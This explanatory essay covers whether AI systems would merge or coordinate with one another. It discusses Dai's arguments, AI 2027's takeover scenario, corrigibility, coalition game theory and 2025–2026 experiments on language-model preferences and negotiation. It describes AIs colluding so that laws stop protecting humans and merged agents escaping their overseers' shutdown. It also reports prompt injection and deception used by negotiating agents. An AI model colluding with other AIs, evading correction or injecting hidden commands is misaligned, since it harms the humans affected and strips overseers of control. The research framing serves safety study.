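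Dai thought the process might stop when only two groups remain. Minds that can't merge, but can rewrite themselves to share a goal, may need a trusted third party to verify the change, and at that point there is none. Merging is also limited because an AI will refuse any merger that gives its own goal too small a chance, as in Dai's case of the paperclips and staples.

### Would laws among AIs protect humans?

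Dai's short 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* drew two consequences from the idea. One concerns the economist Robin Hanson's proposal, in *Prefer Law To Values*, that people should worry less about giving robots the right values than about sharing a good law with them. Hanson compares preparing for a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, they have a reason to maintain that law.

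Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Laws would then protect only humans, and work to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile.

Humans might lose this protection even without a full merger. One reader pointed out that the European colonial powers often fought one another, yet still divided up much of the world between them. A Native American would have been wrong to expect to benefit from the laws that European nations used among themselves.

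*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explores the same worry in a fictional scenario with two endings. In one, an American and a Chinese superintelligence propose to end an arms race by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. The governments believe that it will want both countries to flourish, but it is a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and it later kills almost everyone.

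A note in *AI 2027* explains why neither side would cheat during the replacement. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its computers run the new AI, it has to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's computers. It could hide some data centres, but the rest of its own infrastructure would soon be used to hunt for them.

The follow-up story, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes a looser merger, in which a Chinese AI and a stolen copy of an American one run hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves as one interdependent organisation. Later the same month, the Chinese developer freezes all the copies derived from the American AI, which would have been harder if the two had become a single program.

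### AIs that humans can switch off

Dai also argued that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible or that answers to different people. A corrigible AI lets humans shut down or change both it and any successors it builds. If the merged AI obeyed the corrigible AI's overseers, they could stop it from pursuing the other AI's goal. If it didn't, the corrigible AI would have built a successor that its overseers couldn't control. AIs that can merge might therefore outcompete corrigible ones, so a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

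The obstacle may make a merger less attractive without ruling it out. Suppose an AI that isn't corrigible would get 50 units alone and 54 from a merger, but nothing if the overseers shut the joint agent down. It should still merge if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below about 7%. It could accept a higher risk in return for a larger share, which would have to come from the corrigible AI's side.

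### How easily would AIs coordinate?

Hanson found it implausible that AI would be vastly better at coordination, and had written earlier that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. Dai replied that most of the difficulty of coordinating seems to come from differences in values. Dai also argued more generally, without relying on merging, that AI designers can explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and that competition will favour them.

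Another reader doubted that competition favours cooperation, because an organism does even better if it benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. But mutual cooperation may be harder to enforce among AIs than among people, because a program that breaks an agreement might copy itself anywhere in the world, while a person has a body that the police can find.

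Readers also questioned whether AIs would have utility functions that anyone could extract and combine. Dai suggested that an AI might isolate the part of its neural network that evaluates outcomes, so that a joint agent could maximise a weighted average of two AIs' evaluations. Dai expected AIs that couldn't isolate this part to lose out to AIs that could.

Others accept that AIs will eventually coordinate very well but expect this ability to grow gradually. In a separate online discussion, one participant argued that humans will probably hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. At that point, the participant argued, AIs would still have separate goals and varying amounts of power, and even the strong ones would usually use fewer resources by relying on law than by going to war. Power would also concentrate gradually, so people could see the harm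 coming and respond. A critic replied that gradual growth doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent.

If this view is right, a single agent could still emerge as predicted, but Hanson's laws would have time to matter. The outcome would depend on whether institutions built during that period could survive once the AIs no longer needed them.

### Three AIs and an empty core

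Three or more parties can all gain from a general merger and still be unable to agree on one, because some of them may do better by leaving the others out. In cooperative game theory, a division of the total gain avoids this problem, and is said to be in the core, if no group of parties could get more for its members by breaking away.

Suppose three equally strong AIs share 100 tonnes of metal. If all three merge, they keep all of it. Any two could instead join forces and take everything from the third, but the fight would destroy 10 tonnes. An AI on its own could not keep any of the metal.

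An even split gives each AI 33.3 tonnes, but A and B could together take 90 and get 45 each. C could then offer B 50 tonnes to change sides, keeping 40 for itself. A, now left with nothing, could offer C 45. This can go on forever because the core is empty. A division in the core would have to give every pair at least 90 tonnes, or at least 270 across the three pairs. That total counts each AI twice, so the AIs would need at least 270/2 = 135 tonnes, and they have only 100.

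The core is no longer empty if the fight would destroy at least a third of the metal. A pair could then secure at most 66.7 tonnes, which is what the two would get from an even three-way split. So a merger of all three AIs is more stable when robbing one of them would destroy much of the metal.

The Shapley value is another way to divide the total. Each party gets the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, with all possible orders counted equally. Here an AI adds nothing if it joins first, 90 tonnes if it joins second and 10 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is (0 + 90 + 10)/3 = 33.3 tonnes. Unlike the core, the Shapley value always exists, but two of the AIs still have an incentive to break away.

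A permanent merger ends the cycle of offers in favour of whoever merges first. Once A and B are one agent, C can't tempt either of them away. The new agent could take 90 tonnes by force, and a deal with C would save the other 10. If they follow Nash's rule and split those 10 tonnes equally, A and B get 47.5 tonnes each and C gets 5.

All three AIs may still end up in one agent, but they have a reason to hurry. Even if an AI could count on an even three-way split by waiting, it would rather merge with one partner immediately, unless it saw more than a 30% chance that the partner would cheat it out of everything. AIs in this position might skimp on the checks that make a merger safe.

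### When it pays to stay outside

In other cases, an AI does better to wait. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, gives an example in which the parties contribute to something that benefits them all. It could be research that three AIs fund and share. Each unit of research is worth 1 to every AI, and an AI that funds q units pays q²/2. An AI that hasn't merged funds one unit. Two merged AIs fund two units each because they take account of each other's benefit, and three merged AIs fund three each.

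| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B merge | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| A and B merge, then C joins | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| All three merge at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

C gains more from the merger of A and B than they do, because it gets the extra research without contributing to it. When C joins later, the three divide the further gain of 3 equally, and C keeps its advantage. Each AI would therefore like the other two to merge first.

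A merger can hurt its own members. In another of Heitzig's examples, each further unit contributed is worth less than the last, so when two parties merge and contribute more, the third party cuts its own contribution by one-third. The merged pair ends up about 1.6% worse off, and the third party gains about 8%.

### Agreements inside agreements

Heitzig mainly examines whether a process of this kind ends with everyone in one coalition. In the model, parties can sign an agreement, and the resulting group can then sign a larger one with others. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it. Cancelling an agreement also ends any larger agreement built on it. Depending on the version of the model, cancelling requires the consent of either one member or everyone in the largest agreement that would end. The members divide the gain from each agreement, compared with not having it, and each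 gets a positive share. The model assumes that the total payoff is highest when everyone is included and that parties can make side payments of any size.

Heitzig proves that once the parties reach an all-inclusive agreement, they never cancel it, and that they never settle permanently for anything smaller. They must therefore either reach full agreement or go on forming and cancelling smaller agreements forever. They are certain to reach it in three cases:

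- There are only three parties.
- The parties are impatient enough, and every agreement benefits its members.
- Every party prefers any all-inclusive agreement to any smaller arrangement.

The research example fails the last condition, because an AI gets 4.5 while it stays outside a pair but only 4 if it belongs to the pair that C later joins. With three parties, full agreement is still certain.

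Heitzig found a four-party case in which two pairs took turns forming and dissolving. Every party would have preferred some agreement among all four to this cycle. But the terms of each such agreement depended on who was well placed at signing, and whoever was badly placed at that moment refused. Heitzig later tightened the rules for which moves count as rational, and proved that under the new rules no cycle can run on a fixed schedule. It is still unknown whether the parties could cycle at random forever.

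Patience makes agreement harder to guarantee, because patient parties lose little by holding out for better terms. Fast negotiation has the same effect, because each extra round takes almost no time. Heitzig has neither a proof nor a counterexample for very patient parties that can leave whenever they like, the case automated negotiation most resembles.

The result also depends on which gains the parties divide. If they divide only the immediate gain from an agreement, a party may refuse to sign because signing now would weaken its position later. They can instead divide the gain in everything they expect to receive from then on. If every agreement also leaves its members jointly no worse off by that measure, no party wants to cancel an agreement, and *n* parties reach full agreement after at most *n* − 1 mergers. However, the side payments may have to be very large. In one family of computed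 examples, the largest payment rose from 64 at a discount factor of 0.5 to about 30,000 at 0.9999.

Unlike these agreements, a completed merger can't be cancelled, so the number of separate agents can only fall. Under Heitzig's other assumptions it would eventually fall to one, as Dai predicted, though this could take a long time if each AI waited for the others to merge first. The assumption about side payments is also doubtful for AIs with different goals, because there may be nothing that they all value at a steady rate.

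### Advice for artificial agents, and a warning

Heitzig recommends that software agents divide long-term gains and make their agreements hard to leave without the others' consent. Countries can rarely do this, but software agents could put collateral in escrow or post bonds that they would forfeit if they left.

The recommendation is limited by the model's assumptions. Nobody has private information or makes mistakes, and circumstances never change, so no party can come to regret an agreement that is hard to leave. The parties also share a correct forecast of how the talks will unfold, which Heitzig thinks is a lot to expect of independently designed agents.

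Heitzig also warns that a coalition that is efficient for its members can be a cartel to everyone else. The model includes only the members' payoffs. For example, if competing firms all agree to restrict output, they maximise their joint profit at their customers' expense. Humans living on their savings in Hanson's future would be in the customers' position, so a proof that all AIs would merge would not reassure them.

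### Pressure to simplify goals

In the 2025 discussion with Richard Ngo, Dai also worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, other agents have a reason to adopt such functions, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. Humans and AIs that share human values would have the same reason, and they might fix their goals in a simple form before they understood what those goals should be.

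Ngo at first doubted that agents with explicit utility functions would be competitive enough for this to matter, but then thought of cases that supported Dai. Companies have a fairly explicit goal, to maximise shareholder value, which helps them raise money and merge. Royal marriages could unite countries, such as those that became Spain, because a royal family's interests were much simpler than a whole people's. If a small council were to decide the future of AI, a dictator could easily trade their country's support for a seat, while a democracy might be divided over giving its current leader so much power. Ngo concluded that merging depends mainly on whether others can read an agent's goals, not on whether it maximises expected utility.

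Ngo gave three reasons when asked why he was optimistic. The universe is large enough to allow many deals that benefit everyone. Few agents at any given time want simpler goals, so most share an interest in limiting the pressure to simplify. Finally, under what Ngo calls a generational contract, powerful agents might spend some of their resources on the values of their weaker predecessors, because they will one day have stronger successors themselves.

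Another participant was not persuaded by the argument from the size of the universe, because an agent that values every extra galaxy as much as the last still wants all of them. But this participant agreed that people may not need to simplify their goals. An AI could be instructed to keep humans alive and later give them back their resources, which is easy to state and doesn't require anyone to spell out what humans value. An agent with complicated goals could then propose a similarly simple merger term, though it would have to trust the joint agent to return the resources.

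## What present AI systems show, 2025 and 2026

Most theory about mergers assumes that agents have utility functions that can be written down, weighted and added together. In 2023 Jonathan Paulson objected in an online discussion that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. If they don't, Paulson thought it little more plausible that AIs could merge their goals than that humans could. Paulson also compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI might run a copy of its rival to predict the rival's behavior, but Paulson expected AIs to find it as hard as people do to contain such a copy safely.

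Dai had suggested that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, but thought they would probably also have to look inside those parts to agree on how much weight each would get, because they couldn't bargain over two black boxes. One reply to Paulson argued that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor with compromise values. Experiments on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now bear on parts of this dispute.

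### Do language models have utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility, plus a random amount that varies from choice to choice. For example, if two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and the random amount for each has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the one with the higher average 76% of the time.

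The larger the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, violating transitivity.

Merging agents by a weighted sum of their utilities requires knowing how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as how it ranks them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also compared the utility a model gave a lottery with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, both when the odds were stated and when the model had to judge them itself, as with a future election. In their answers to such questions, more capable models come closer to the coherence that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

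The study also offers some support for Dai's suggestion. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. So researchers can read information about a model's preferences from its internal activity. This doesn't show that the network uses that information to choose, or that a joint agent could act on it. A rival would also have to trust the formula for outcomes that nobody had tested.

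More capable models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. Models with similar utilities can still have a lot to bargain over, because each may want the same thing for itself. For example, two models that assign the same high utility to "You receive a pet parrot" would compete for a single parrot.

Two other findings are relevant to whether a model would accept a merger and keep to its terms. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. An AI that merged would also have to accept a successor with partly different goals, but it would get something in return, and the researchers didn't test such an exchange. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later, no constant discount factor fit its choices. Pitis's theorem about time preferences assumes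 that each party sticks to its own plans, and an agent that discounts like this might not. But GPT-4o never had to carry out a plan, so its answers don't show whether it would stick to one.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that a single noisy utility function explains such choices. They asked seven models to compare every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists, judging which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

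The test uses a stricter form of transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

The test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only C is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. A model with these utilities nearly always picks A over B, but it picks B over C only 54% of the time and A over C only 58%. It fails the test even though it has a single ranking. However, this kind of noise can't explain a true cycle, such as the one found in the model GPT-OSS 20B. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather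 than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". In many cases, this account predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They estimate that Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

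Some of the extra rankings may reflect confusion rather than competing values, since OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five to compare city populations, where there is a right answer. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent. If larger models also have several rankings, a model's demands in merger talks might depend on which ranking it was using at the time.

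### Preferences that don't motivate

A model could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others.

The researchers then told the models that they were competing to produce the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that if a model won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse at these tasks.

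| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the work |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models didn't work harder for the outcomes they had said they preferred. They could have done better, since a plea for effort improved their work, and they noticed what the sponsor would fund, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful.

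Other evidence suggests that models' preferences do affect their behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. So preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour but not others. Until researchers know which, they can't rely on a utility function fitted to a model's answers to predict what the model would demand in a merger, or whether it would bargain hard.

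### How often AI agents reach efficient deals

AI agents handle supplier deals for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Experiments on such agents test the theory of bargaining more directly than the theory of mergers, because an agent that negotiates a price for a client does not give up any of its own goals.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before counting losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players. At the discount factors in the experiment, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gain to delay.

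The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Individual rationality, a standard assumption in bargaining theory, therefore seems to require a certain level of ability.

Deals were much less efficient when the agents had more to discover. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 160 tasks, such as renting a flat or ordering food. The agents negotiated several terms at once without knowing each other's preferences. At most 8.2% of talks ran out of time, but the average deal captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but many of those were lopsided.

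The price in these tasks only moves money between the parties. They create value by trading terms, as when a tenant who doesn't mind a long lease accepts one in return for lower rent. In theory, hidden preferences make some missed trades unavoidable, but part of the loss reflects a lack of skill. One model's scores fell when the researchers removed a step in which it wrote down its guess about the other side's position and tactics. Two AIs settling the terms of a merger would have far more to trade than a landlord and a tenant, and models that miss trades in these tasks would probably also miss many of the gains from merging.

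Agents also have trouble choosing whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the customers' total gain was lower with 100 search results than with three, by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

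Models also chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. In the earlier example of three AIs, where any two can merge and leave the third with little, agents like these would merge with whoever asked first. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### Do stronger models take more from weaker ones?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other versions, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the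 same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. An AI that merged on bad terms might likewise not know it, and it couldn't bargain again afterward.

Liang and Xu found a similar advantage within one company's models. Buying from the same GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But this pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The Nash solution depends only on the possible deals and the fallback, so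 it does not account for habits like these.

Patience mattered most, as expected from Rubinstein's model. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced. A client can misstate its preferences simply by giving its agent a discount factor different from the client's own, but the best factor to give depended on the model and on whether the agent was buying or selling.

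Agents also have to know what their clients want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues found that no single utility function fits models' estimates of what a person would pay for things (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026). In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its client a snowboard he already owned.

### Manipulation

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. In about 120,000 negotiations, agents with friendly instructions reached more deals, while agents with assertive instructions got more from the deals they reached. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the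 higher asking prices.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself in the tournament used prompt injection, which means hiding commands to the other model in ordinary text. The commands made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, and the agent then questioned any offer worse than what those positions showed it could get. Economists who study misreporting assume that a party can keep its preferences private, which prompt injection can prevent. But opponents rated the agent among the worst 4% to deal with. The agent with the best overall results prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards against leaking its plans.

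Bansal and colleagues let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the business that used them.

Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a flawed merger contract. Their scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped in an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century. Both models tested as sellers spotted such clauses and refused. A flaw in a joint agent's design would be harder to spot, because it could be anywhere in a large program instead of in a sentence of plain English.

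Some developers treat deception as a skill to improve. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a contest for negotiating programs, plans to reward its 2027 entrants for both the deals they make and how well they mislead their opponents.

### Games in which the players can read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

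They then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input, and after every ten-round match the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

All three types generally scored best against the honest agents, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also calculated what would happen if successful types spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

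These results don't show that reading code helps agents cooperate. The main experiments had no comparison group with hidden code, and repeated play can produce cooperation even when agents can't read each other's code. After the first match, the programs also made less use of their opponent's code and relied more on how the opponent had played. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) proves that even when programs can read each other's code perfectly, some that one would expect to cheat each other end up cooperating, and some that one would expect to cooperate end up cheating.

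The experiment doesn't address Paulson's point about MRI scans either, because the agents read short Python programs, not the networks that wrote them. It does resemble secure joint construction in one way, because a model that others can't read writes a simple, readable program to act for it. Unlike in secure joint construction, though, each player kept its own program and could replace it after every match.

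### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have offered AI agents a joint successor or asked agents with different goals to agree on one objective for a new agent to pursue. In all the bargaining experiments above, the agents worked for clients or for payoffs that researchers had assigned.

Researchers could adapt the open-source games to test a simple merger, in which each model submits a joint program and a fallback, as in the two-player model that Dai's readers studied. They could compare the results with games in which the models could only read each other's code and games in which they could only talk.

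Such a test would still use goals that came from a prompt. To find out whether AIs would merge for their own reasons, researchers would need models whose preferences reliably affect what they do. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that the preferences of the models they tested may not reliably have this effect.
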